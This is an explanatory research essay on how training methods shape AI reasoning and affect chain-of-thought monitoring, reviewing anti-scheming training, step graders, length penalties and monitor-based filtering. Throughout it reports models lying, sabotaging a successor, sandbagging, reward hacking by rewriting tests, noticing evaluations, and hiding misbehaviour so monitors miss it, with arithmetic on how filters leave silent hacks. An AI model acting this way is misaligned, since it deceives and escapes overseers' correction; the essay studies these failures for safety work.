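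They then compared o1 with o1-preview, which was trained without the RL stage. By the counts in their table, o1 lied in 123 of 150 runs and o1-preview in 61 of 151, though their text gives much lower rates for both. The models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, a judge that can't see the reasoning makes the answers less honest but doesn't change the reasoning. A developer can then still catch the lie by reading the reasoning, which isn't possible for a user who sees only the answer.

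### Training against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. When training makes the signs of scheming disappear, the model may only have become better at hiding it.

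The researchers wrote a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception. It requires the model to report violations and to refuse a task that it can't do within the rules, and it allows no exceptions based on rationalisations such as the greater good. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to cite and apply these rules in a narrow set of simulated tasks that gave the model an incentive to break a rule secretly.

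The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently using different methods. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging among the behaviours they covered, in settings from software engineering to game theory. The researchers counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They also counted how often the reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated.

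| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in tests quite unlike the training. The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. Deception in those conversations, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured these conversations differently and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

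Apollo also tested how well the training held up. After further training on capabilities such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert action rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model treated the rules slightly more like suggestions. In another test, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which they called GPT-5, and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but with more effort they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. They had not tried to make the model resist the training, as a real schemer might.

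The remaining failures were rare but sometimes serious. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the rules, while in others it discussed them and acted covertly anyway. In a very few, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

OpenAI and Apollo learned much of this by reading the models' reasoning, which training had shaped. OpenAI warns that reading a model's goals from its reasoning works only "without optimization pressure on the chain of thought". Apollo says the study relied on legible reasoning for training as well as analysis, but neither organisation specifies in its summary whether a grader read the reasoning during RL. If none did, the pressure came only from imitation, which gives a model little reason to hide anything. A grader that scored the reasoning would have created much the same incentive to hide scheming as in Baker's experiment,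 making the near-disappearance of visible scheming harder to trust.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that realises it is taking a test may behave well only for that reason. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers edited o3's reasoning and let the model continue. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being evaluated and less common when they added them.

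But the increase in these remarks can't explain most of o3's improvement. They appeared in an extra 2.2% of its samples after training, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if all the extra samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only about a sixth of the fall. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 4.6 points out of 8.4, or slightly more than half. Both estimates leave out any suspicion that the models didn't write down, so the true shares could be larger.

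Such remarks can also become more common without anti-scheming training. During an experimental RL run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked at this run more closely. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model has been given, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming became more common even in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

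The run was part of o3's training, so the researchers could compare a late version from it with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. The change varied greatly between environments. In one that pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test for sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

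The results in the log environment look like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing about oversight. Deliberative alignment was part of the training in between, though not necessarily all of it, so we can't isolate its effect from these figures. Training could stop a model from writing about oversight without making it hard to monitor in general, because a model needs very little written reasoning to notice a test.

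### Guidance or recitation

On the favourable view, deliberative alignment teaches the model a procedure it actually uses, in which it recalls a rule, compares it with the situation and acts on the result. OpenAI credits this procedure for the good results in unfamiliar environments, because the model referred to its specification there too. Such reasoning would also help a monitor, which could see which rule the model had applied and check whether it fitted the case.

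The sceptical view is that fine-tuning teaches the model to write about rules, while something else may decide what it does. The RL stage may not correct this, because a judge that sees only answers neither rewards nor penalises citing a rule. A habit of reciting rules can therefore survive as long as it doesn't make the answers worse. Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* doesn't discuss monitoring but raises a related worry. It argues that the method helps a well-aligned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but that a model with the wrong aims will only get better at pursuing them.

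The worst case for monitoring would be a model that cites the rules to justify breaking them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that RL on misaligned preferences can produce this behaviour. Its models gave plausible reasons for actions that violated a constitution in their prompt. Such reasoning can faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision and still mislead a monitor. However, the cause was RL that rewarded the wrong behaviour, not imitation of good reasoning.

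The editing experiment on o3 could be adapted to test whether a model is guided by a rule or only recites it. Researchers could take runs in which a model cites the rule against covert action and then behaves honestly, replace the citation with a rule that permits covert action, and let the model continue. If its behaviour changes, the written rule was guiding it. If it stays honest, training may have made it honest regardless of the text. That would be good, but a monitor could then learn less from seeing the model cite a rule. An edit might also change behaviour by making the chain of thought read unnaturally, so the researchers would need to compare it with edits of similar size that leave the rule intact.

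The runs in which the trained model still misbehaves matter even more, because a monitor has to catch them. If the training has only made covert actions rarer, the reasoning behind the remaining ones should be as revealing as before. If the model has instead learned to recite the rules, more of the remaining actions should come with reassuring talk about the rules, and a monitor that reads the reasoning should catch a smaller share of them. But at a rate of 0.4%, researchers would need about 25,000 runs to collect 100 covert actions by o3. Collecting them only from scenarios that the model can recognise as tests would also bias the sample.

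A planted goal would make such a test easier to interpret. When researchers have trained a model to sabotage its successor, GPT-5, they know what candid reasoning about the sabotage would have to mention. If the model still sabotages GPT-5 after anti-scheming training and says so in its reasoning, that reasoning remains useful to a monitor. If it cites the rule against covert actions and then carries out the sabotage, the training has taught it to disguise what it is doing.

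## Rewards for correct steps, short reasoning and readable language

Deliberative alignment shapes reasoning mainly through examples. Developers can also score the reasoning directly during RL, often for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as reducing mistakes, using fewer tokens or keeping the model to one language. Korbak and colleagues count rewards for valid steps, brevity and style as direct supervision, which risks making the reasoning less faithful, but they think such rewards could also make it safer and help with tasks whose results are hard to check.

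None of these rewards targets misbehaviour, so it isn't obvious that they give a model anything to hide.

### How a grader scores steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. It is usually a language model trained on solutions with a label on every step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) got these labels from human annotators. An annotator saw a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. This was a step that stated something incorrect, or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every earlier step was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". A true statement can therefore be labelled "incorrect", because the label records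 whether the solution is still on track.

After training on such labels, the grader gives each new step a probability of being correct. Suppose it gives four steps 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores the whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, which here gives about 0.56. Another method takes the minimum, 0.60, so the score depends only on the weakest step.

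The two methods treat long solutions differently. Twenty steps that score 0.98 each have a product of about 0.67, and forty have a product of about 0.45, but the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. A model trained on the product can therefore get a higher reward by writing fewer steps, even if they are no sounder. A formula in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same effect. It rewards each step with the logarithm of its probability, which is never above zero, so extra steps can only lower the total reward.

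Developers can use the scores to rank answers or to train the model. For ranking, the model writes many solutions and the grader helps pick the best one. Ranking doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model to write differently. RL on the scores directly trains the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

### What step labels achieved

Uesato and colleagues tried both uses with a 70-billion-parameter model and step labels for 1,560 solutions. For ranking, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. For RL, it wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest and continued from there. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the finished solutions. For comparison, they built a second reward model that also read the steps but was trained only on whether the final answer was right.

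| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then RL with the outcome-trained grader | Outcome-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
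| Imitation, then RL with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Step labels made little difference to the number of wrong answers, but a bigger difference to the reasoning. With RL on final answers alone and a majority vote, about a fifth of the correct answers came with at least one faulty step. Such reasoning is a poor guide for a monitor, because the written steps don't properly lead to the answer. Supervising the steps could make a chain of thought more informative in this respect.

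The outcome-trained grader did about as well as the process reward model, and the annotators disagreed too often for the small differences between the two models to mean much. The outcome-trained grader's scores matched the human step labels more closely than the outcome labels it was trained on. So a grader that reads the steps can put pressure on them even if nobody has labelled any.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to MATH, a set of competition problems. People again checked every step of the training solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the resulting grader improved performance by about 8% over one trained on outcomes. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the grader's accuracy as 78.2%, a leading result at the time. As in most of Uesato's comparisons, the gain came from using the grader to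 choose among finished solutions.

### Why DeepSeek did without them

DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH without a process reward model. DeepSeek tried one early on and gives three reasons for dropping it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it in response takes more computing power. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking answers and guiding a search.

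DeepSeek saw this kind of hacking with another learned grader, one that scored helpfulness. As training went on, the model's reward rose while its performance on programming problems fell. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can likewise exploit quirks of the grader without reasoning any better, and advises against relying on those scores as the main reward.

Researchers have since found cheaper sources of labels. One method continues a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, so six successes out of eight give a score of 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a grader that reads ordinary language. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader judges both the steps and the final result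 but is rewarded in training only for its judgment of the result. Its judgments of the steps then serve as labels.

Researchers now often combine step scores with a check on the outcome. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores to remove attempts where good reasoning leads to a wrong answer or bad reasoning to a correct one. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to questions that require looking up documents. Its grader checks whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. The scores then help select better and worse attempts for the model to learn from. Most research on step graders still concerns formal reasoning, where correctness is easier to establish.

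### When a step grader punishes an admission

Suppose the model working on the Roman numerals writes that MCMXC is 2,210, because it added all the letters and ignored the subtraction rule. A step grader marks this down. The model made the mistake unknowingly and isn't hiding anything, and the most reliable way for it to score better is to learn the rule. If it left the line out but still wrote code with the same mistake, that wouldn't help much, because the code would fail the third test.

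A model might write, "the tests only use three numerals, so I can just return those three values". This describes the tests correctly, so a grader that checks only for false statements and bad arithmetic should accept it. But under the second half of Uesato's definition it is a major mistake, because the model would have to abandon this plan before it could write a function that works for every numeral. A grader that applies this rule penalises the model for writing down its plan to cheat.

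The penalty matters if the hack still passes the tests. In the toy calculation, honest work had a task score of 0.4 and hacking had 0.9. Suppose the developer adds the score of the weakest step to the task score. The weakest step scores 0.95 unless the grader gives the admission of the hack 0.20.

| Behaviour | Grader checks only whether steps are true | Grader also rejects shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
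| Honest work | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Open hacking | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Concealed hacking | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The first grader does nothing to stop hacking, but it doesn't reward the model for hiding it. With the second, open hacking scores lower than honest work, and concealed hacking scores highest. This creates the same incentive as including a chain-of-thought monitor's output in the reward, even though the developer only meant to reward good reasoning.

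The incentive to conceal a hack therefore depends on where the step labels come from. If they come from continuations checked by the three tests, the line about the three values will score close to 1, since nearly every continuation from it passes. If the developer adds hidden tests, the line will score close to 0, but so will the finished hack, so the model gains nothing by concealing it. In both cases, the labels tend to agree with the outcome grader. A person or a language model that judges the steps may recognise a hack that the tests accept, and that disagreement gives the model a reason to conceal the hack just when a developer most wants someone to read the reasoning.

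*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that avoids this problem in principle. The researchers saw a model reason that it had enough evidence to answer a question, then refuse on the grounds that it had none, so they added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision. An admitted plan to write a three-entry table, followed by that table, would score well. But a false justification that leads to the same table would also score well, so the reward doesn't guarantee candour.

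Step graders can also discourage a model from writing down doubts and false starts. Under the first-mistake rule, every step from the first mistake onwards is labelled "incorrect", even if the model notices the mistake and recovers. Reasoning models often recover this way. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned from outcomes and formatting alone, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. A grader that penalised false starts could lead the model to present only the approach that worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A monitor would then read a tidy argument and miss the model's uncertainty, even if the model had never planned to misbehave.

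Although DeepSeek avoided step graders, it did grade the content of R1's reasoning for safety. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety reward model, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe", scored the reasoning too. If R1 reasoned through a dangerous request in detail and then refused it, the safety model could still lower its score for the reasoning. This penalty on what the reasoning reveals is much like the filters that some developers use to keep displayed reasoning inoffensive. DeepSeek used rewards from these two models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage, partly because more steps could lead to reward hacking.

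### Rewarding readable language

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If 900 of 1,000 words are English and the target is English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward.

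DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for consistent language. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with the reward performed about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning that they can read.

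This reward supervises the chain of thought directly, but it gives a model very little reason to hide misbehaviour. The admission about the three test values gets the full reward as long as it is in English, and an innocent-sounding replacement would get no more. The reward may even help monitoring, especially when people have to check a case themselves.

The reward measures vocabulary, not clarity. A chain of thought in clipped English shorthand, or in English words with private meanings, would still score 1. A model could also raise its score by adding English filler instead of translating. If 100 of 500 words are Chinese, the reward is 0.8, and adding 500 words of filler raises it to 0.9. The small loss in coding also suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, so a developer who cares only about performance has a reason to drop the reward.

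### Penalising length

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers often train models to write less. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three common methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and then checks the answer. An attempt that would have finished in time feels no pressure.
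- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts points for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares attempts at the same problem, and correct attempts earn more if they are shorter than the others.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used a variant of the third method on GPT-OSS-120B. The model made eight attempts at each science question, and length affected the reward only if all eight were right. Attempts at or below the median length then kept the full reward of 1, and longer ones lost up to all of it. With a median of 700 tokens and a maximum of 1,100, an attempt of 900 tokens would score 0.5.

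A language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained everything needed to reach the final output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two. Training used questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems. The tests used GPQA's Diamond subset, the broader exam MMLU-Pro and competition problems from AIME.

| Test | Score before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
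|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The monitorability score fell by about 8% on GPQA-Diamond and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. These losses are modest for a large cut in length. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median chain of thought shrank from 681 tokens to 230. Further training recovered part of the lost monitorability. The score is a judge's opinion of how complete and readable the reasoning is, so it doesn't measure how many cases of cheating a monitor would miss.

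The length penalty removed more than padding. Accuracy fell on all three tests, by far the most on AIME, which suggests that the model carried its habit of short reasoning over to problems that needed more. The researchers also looked for passages that measurably changed the probability of the model's final answer. The density of these passages should have risen if the penalty had cut only filler, but it went from 29.0% to 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error, while the number of sentences fell by about two thirds.

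A compressed chain of thought can leave a step unexplained. In one example, the question was how an excited hydrogen atom decays in two steps. The model wrote down a rule that allows three intermediate states, then kept only one of them without explaining why. A reader can't tell whether it excluded the other two for a reason or by mistake.

### Losing information without hiding it

The length penalty depends only on the number of tokens. Training tends to keep a sentence if it improves the chance of a correct answer by enough to outweigh the penalty for its length. In the example with a median of 700 tokens and a maximum of 1,100, a 20-token sentence in an attempt above the median lowers the reward by 20/400, or 0.05. The model can write its three-entry table without mentioning the tests, so dropping the admission raises the reward by 0.05 without making a correct answer less likely. The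 same is true of a remark that the user probably wants a general function, if the model would write one anyway, so the penalty favors removing two sentences that would be useful to a monitor.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* explains this as a mismatch between two uses of the same text. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a good answer, but the monitor uses it to predict something else, so reasoning can be sufficient for the answer and still lack information the monitor needs. Penalising flagged reasoning has a different effect, because it rewards a model for replacing an admission with something innocent. A length penalty applies equally to an admission and a replacement of the same length, so the model is penalised least if it writes neither.

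Brevity can still make reasoning misleading. In an intervention test on medical questions, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a sentence (the cue) that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that most colleagues favoured it. When a trained version of Qwen3-8B worked to a target of 512 tokens and gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the cue in 40% of cases, compared with 6% for the original model. The smaller Qwen3-4B kept the cue but presented it as support for its own clinical argument in 37% of cases, up from 11% before training. In one case, it wrote that colleagues "correctly identify" the wrong answer. The training did not reward deception, but a monitor would probably take the cue for an afterthought.

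The losses were large only under heavy compression. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B's g-mean² score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 at the 512-token target, and the other two models also lost more than 0.2. In most other settings, the drop was 0.1 or less. In a test for sycophancy, where the cue was the user's opinion, no model lost more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Mentioning that a user leans left takes only a few words, and the shortened reasoning usually opened with a summary of the user's profile.

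The L1 results also help distinguish the effects of brevity from those of concealment. The 512-token and 3,000-token settings use the same trained weights and differ only in the length target given in the prompt. With the 3,000-token target, Qwen3-4B wrote chains of thought close to their original length and lost little monitorability. If training had taught it to conceal the cue's influence, raising the target shouldn't have made it so much more monitorable.

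The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning ended up. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 on the medical questions and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

Shorter reasoning reduced faithfulness more, which the researchers measured by whether a model's reasoning on one case helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. This measure fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose and named glucose as the reason. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose, but its predictions no longer reliably followed glucose levels. A monitor that read only one of these chains of thought could not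 detect this inconsistency.

Some results, however, favour shorter reasoning. A group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and slightly more faithful. Xiong and colleagues found that allowing a 1.5-billion-parameter model longer responses during RL made it less monitorable in most domains, and they suggest that tighter limits encourage more informative reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models avoided that penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, which makes a simple word count too low. A developer who penalises length may therefore also need to reward language consistency.

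## Discarding samples that a monitor flags

Instead of penalising a model for flagged reasoning, a developer can use rejection sampling, which means drawing several samples and discarding those that a monitor flags. No sample loses points for what its chain of thought contains, but whether this is gentler than a penalty depends on what the developer does with the samples that pass.

### Choosing outputs and choosing training data

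Suppose a monitor flags an attempt at the Roman-numeral task because its chain of thought plans a three-entry table. If the model is already in use, the developer can discard that attempt and let the model try again. The user gets a different answer, but the model's weights don't change. Given the same prompt again, the model is just as likely to plan the table and write the plan down, and the monitor is just as likely to catch it.

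Resampling helps little when a model misbehaves on nearly every attempt, because there may be no better sample to select. Baker and colleagues compared resampling with including the monitor's verdict in the reward and reported "mixed results", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

A developer can also use a monitor to filter examples before fine-tuning a model on them, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. The filtering then affects the weights, because the model learns to imitate the examples that passed. The same happens if the developer saves outputs that passed the monitor in deployment and trains on them later.

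The developer can then sample from the fine-tuned model, filter the new samples and fine-tune again. After several rounds, the monitor's earlier mistakes have influenced the model that produces the samples.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 70% of a model's samples are honest, 27% misbehave and say so in the chain of thought, and 3% misbehave silently. The monitor flags 2% of the honest samples, 95% of the open misbehaviour and 10% of the silent misbehaviour. Of every 100 samples, 68.6 honest ones pass, along with 1.35 that misbehave openly and 2.7 that misbehave silently. If the fine-tuned model reproduces this mixture exactly, and the developer then repeats the process, the results are:

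| | Before filtering | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that misbehave | 30% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Samples that misbehave silently | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Silent share of misbehaviour | 10% | 67% | 97% |
| Misbehaviour the monitor catches (recall) | 86.5% | 38% | 12% |
| Flags that are correct | 95% | 53% | 19% |

The model's behaviour improves a lot. Even the misbehaviour that gets past the monitor becomes a little rarer, falling from about 4.1% of samples to 3.4% and then 3.1%. In the earlier example, by contrast, the penalty halved the number of hacks but made undetected ones nine times as common. The filter therefore works well for a developer who cares only about how often this model does harm.

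But the monitor becomes a much worse guide to how the model behaves. Over the two rounds, misbehaviour becomes about 8 times rarer, while correct flags become about 59 times rarer. A developer who counted confirmed cases would conclude that misbehaviour had almost disappeared. Each flag investigated would also be less likely to reveal misbehaviour, since about four in five would be false alarms.

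Silent misbehaviour becomes more common in the first round because 90% of it passes the filter, compared with 73% of all samples. To make it rarer, the monitor would have to flag more than 27% of it.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* applies similar reasoning to whole models. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, schemers a monitor can detect and schemers it can't. If training eliminates only the detectable schemers, aligned models and undetectable schemers both become more likely. To avoid increasing the risk of an undetectable schemer, training must also raise the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. This ratio must grow by a factor of at least 1 plus the initial ratio of detectable schemers to aligned models. If the 70%, 27% and 3% described models instead of samples, the factor would be 1 + 27/70, or about 1.4.

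The more schemers the monitor finds, the larger this factor has to be, so the post recommends more caution as detections increase. This seems right if the detections come from many separately trained models, but detections from a single model may just provide more examples of what to avoid. In the comments, the post's author defends training on cases that a monitor finds if the failures are frequent and individually minor, such as sandbagging.

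The table assumes that the model copies the filtered mixture and learns nothing else from it. How a model would actually generalise from fine-tuning is an empirical question. It might learn from mostly honest examples to be honest more generally, which would improve on these figures, or it might pick up something undesirable that the filter missed.

### How far one selection can move a model

Developers often select samples by score instead of passing or failing each one. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n samples and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which here would be the one the monitor rates least suspicious. Llama 2's developers fine-tuned their model on samples selected this way, though they scored them for general quality.

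Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied how far this selection moves the distribution of outputs. They measured the distance by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected outputs are under the new distribution than under the old one. They proved that it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the limit is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and only 5.9 for n = 1,000.

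Earlier papers often treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. This is the largest divergence any selection can produce, but the expression keeps growing with n. The expression is nearly exact when n is small and every individual output is very unlikely, so it should often be accurate for long chains of thought, provided the monitor gives each one a different score.

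Their formula for the selected distribution also implies that no output can become more than n times as likely. If a model conceals a hack in one sample out of a million, best-of-four selection can raise the rate to at most four in a million. One round of selection therefore can't make a very rare form of concealment common. But the limit applies to each round separately, so ten rounds could in principle multiply the rate by about a million.

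A small shift in the distribution can greatly reduce a monitor's recall. The first filter in the table shifts the distribution by at most log(1/0.7265), or 0.32, which is less than the limit for best-of-three. It still cuts the monitor's recall by more than half, because nearly all the samples it removes contain misbehaviour that the monitor could detect.

### Why repeated filtering comes close to RL

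*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on an RL objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the proof for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The same proof works if the reward is 1 when the monitor passes a sample and 0 when the monitor flags it.

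RL would maximise the new model's chance of passing. The developer has samples from the old model, so each passing sample needs a weight of u, its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, we get

chance of passing ≥ constant + average over old samples of (pass × log new probability).

Here "pass" is 1 if the sample gets past the monitor and 0 if it is flagged, and the constant doesn't depend on the new model. Supervised fine-tuning on the passing samples maximises the last term, so it raises a lower bound on the model's chance of getting past the monitor, even though the developer never wrote down a reward.

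The two sides are equal when the new model is the same as the old one, and the gap can widen as the models diverge. Drawing fresh samples closes the gap. With fresh samples before every small update, fine-tuning follows the same gradient as a basic RL algorithm with rewards of 1 and 0. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes repeated filtering this way.

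The resemblance also appears in practice. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, a version of repeated filtering. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. PPO, a more complex RL algorithm, reached 52.5%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs soon became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

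A model might therefore explore less under a monitor-based filter than under a penalty, and so be slower to discover new ways of concealing misbehaviour. The filter would still reinforce any methods of concealment that the model already used.

Developers usually also want samples that solve the task, and selecting for this can reverse the filter's effect. In the table, the monitor passes 98% of honest samples and 90% of silent misbehaviour, so silent misbehaviour slowly becomes rarer after the first round. Suppose the developer also discards samples that fail the tests, and that 40% of honest samples and 90% of hacks pass them, in line with the task scores in the penalty example. Then 39% of honest samples survive each round, compared with 81% of silent hacks. Silent hacks roughly double relative to honest work each round and outnumber it after five rounds, while open hacks almost disappear.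 As before, training favours concealment because silent hacking is still rewarded, even though the developer never penalises an admission.

### Experiments with filtered training

Few published experiments fine-tune a model on reasoning that a monitor has filtered and then measure how well a monitor can still read the model's reasoning. The closest ones test only parts of this process.

*Steering RL Training* compared discarding flagged samples with penalising them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of cases. After ordinary RL, it exploited the loophole 79% of the time.

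With a perfect monitor, penalizing flagged samples held the hacking rate at about zero, and discarding them held it at 0.9%. It is surprising that any hacking remained after discarding, since no hack had contributed to training. The researchers attribute this to attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These didn't count as hacks, so they passed the filter and reinforced the habit of replacing the test function.

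The difference between discarding flagged samples and penalising them was clearer with imperfect monitors. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged samples and in one that penalised them. Discarding only withholds reinforcement from flagged behaviour, whereas a penalty makes it less likely. Discarding also left fewer samples in each update, so a hack that the monitor missed could have a large effect. However, it did slightly less harm to the model's coding ability.

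In the runs where hacking took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end. This fits the arithmetic, but the researchers had too few runs to be confident that the model had learned to exploit the monitor's errors. The figure also combines runs that used penalties with runs that discarded samples. The researchers had also turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about chains of thought.

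*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* trained on filtered reasoning, but filtered it by outcome. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with one incorrect test each and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. The researchers kept only solutions that didn't cheat, checked them by hand and removed the prompt before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the prompt in, training on honest solutions reduced cheating.

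The honest solutions often came with reasoning about cheating. Half of the chains of thought mentioned the tests, and in 32% the model said it intended to pass them. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect results before deciding to implement the correct logic first. The training data didn't include the prompt that would have explained such thoughts, so the model apparently learned to have them unprompted and sometimes to act on them. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often to begin with.

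This result gives developers a reason to let a filter read the chain of thought, because a filter that checks only outcomes can leave in reasoning that leads to cheating later. A filter that reads the chain of thought might remove that reasoning, but it would also tend to remove admissions and leave silent misbehaviour, as in the table. The researchers acknowledge that training against a monitor for suspicious intentions could be useful, but note that Mowshowitz calls this technique forbidden. They did not test whether removing the suspicious reasoning would have prevented the extra cheating.

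Filtered samples may also pass on misbehavior from the model that produced them. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model that learned to hack, removed the hacks from its outputs and trained another model on the rest. The second model still hacked and showed other misalignment. One possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs that don't visibly express them. If so, which model produced the samples may matter as much as how well the filter works.

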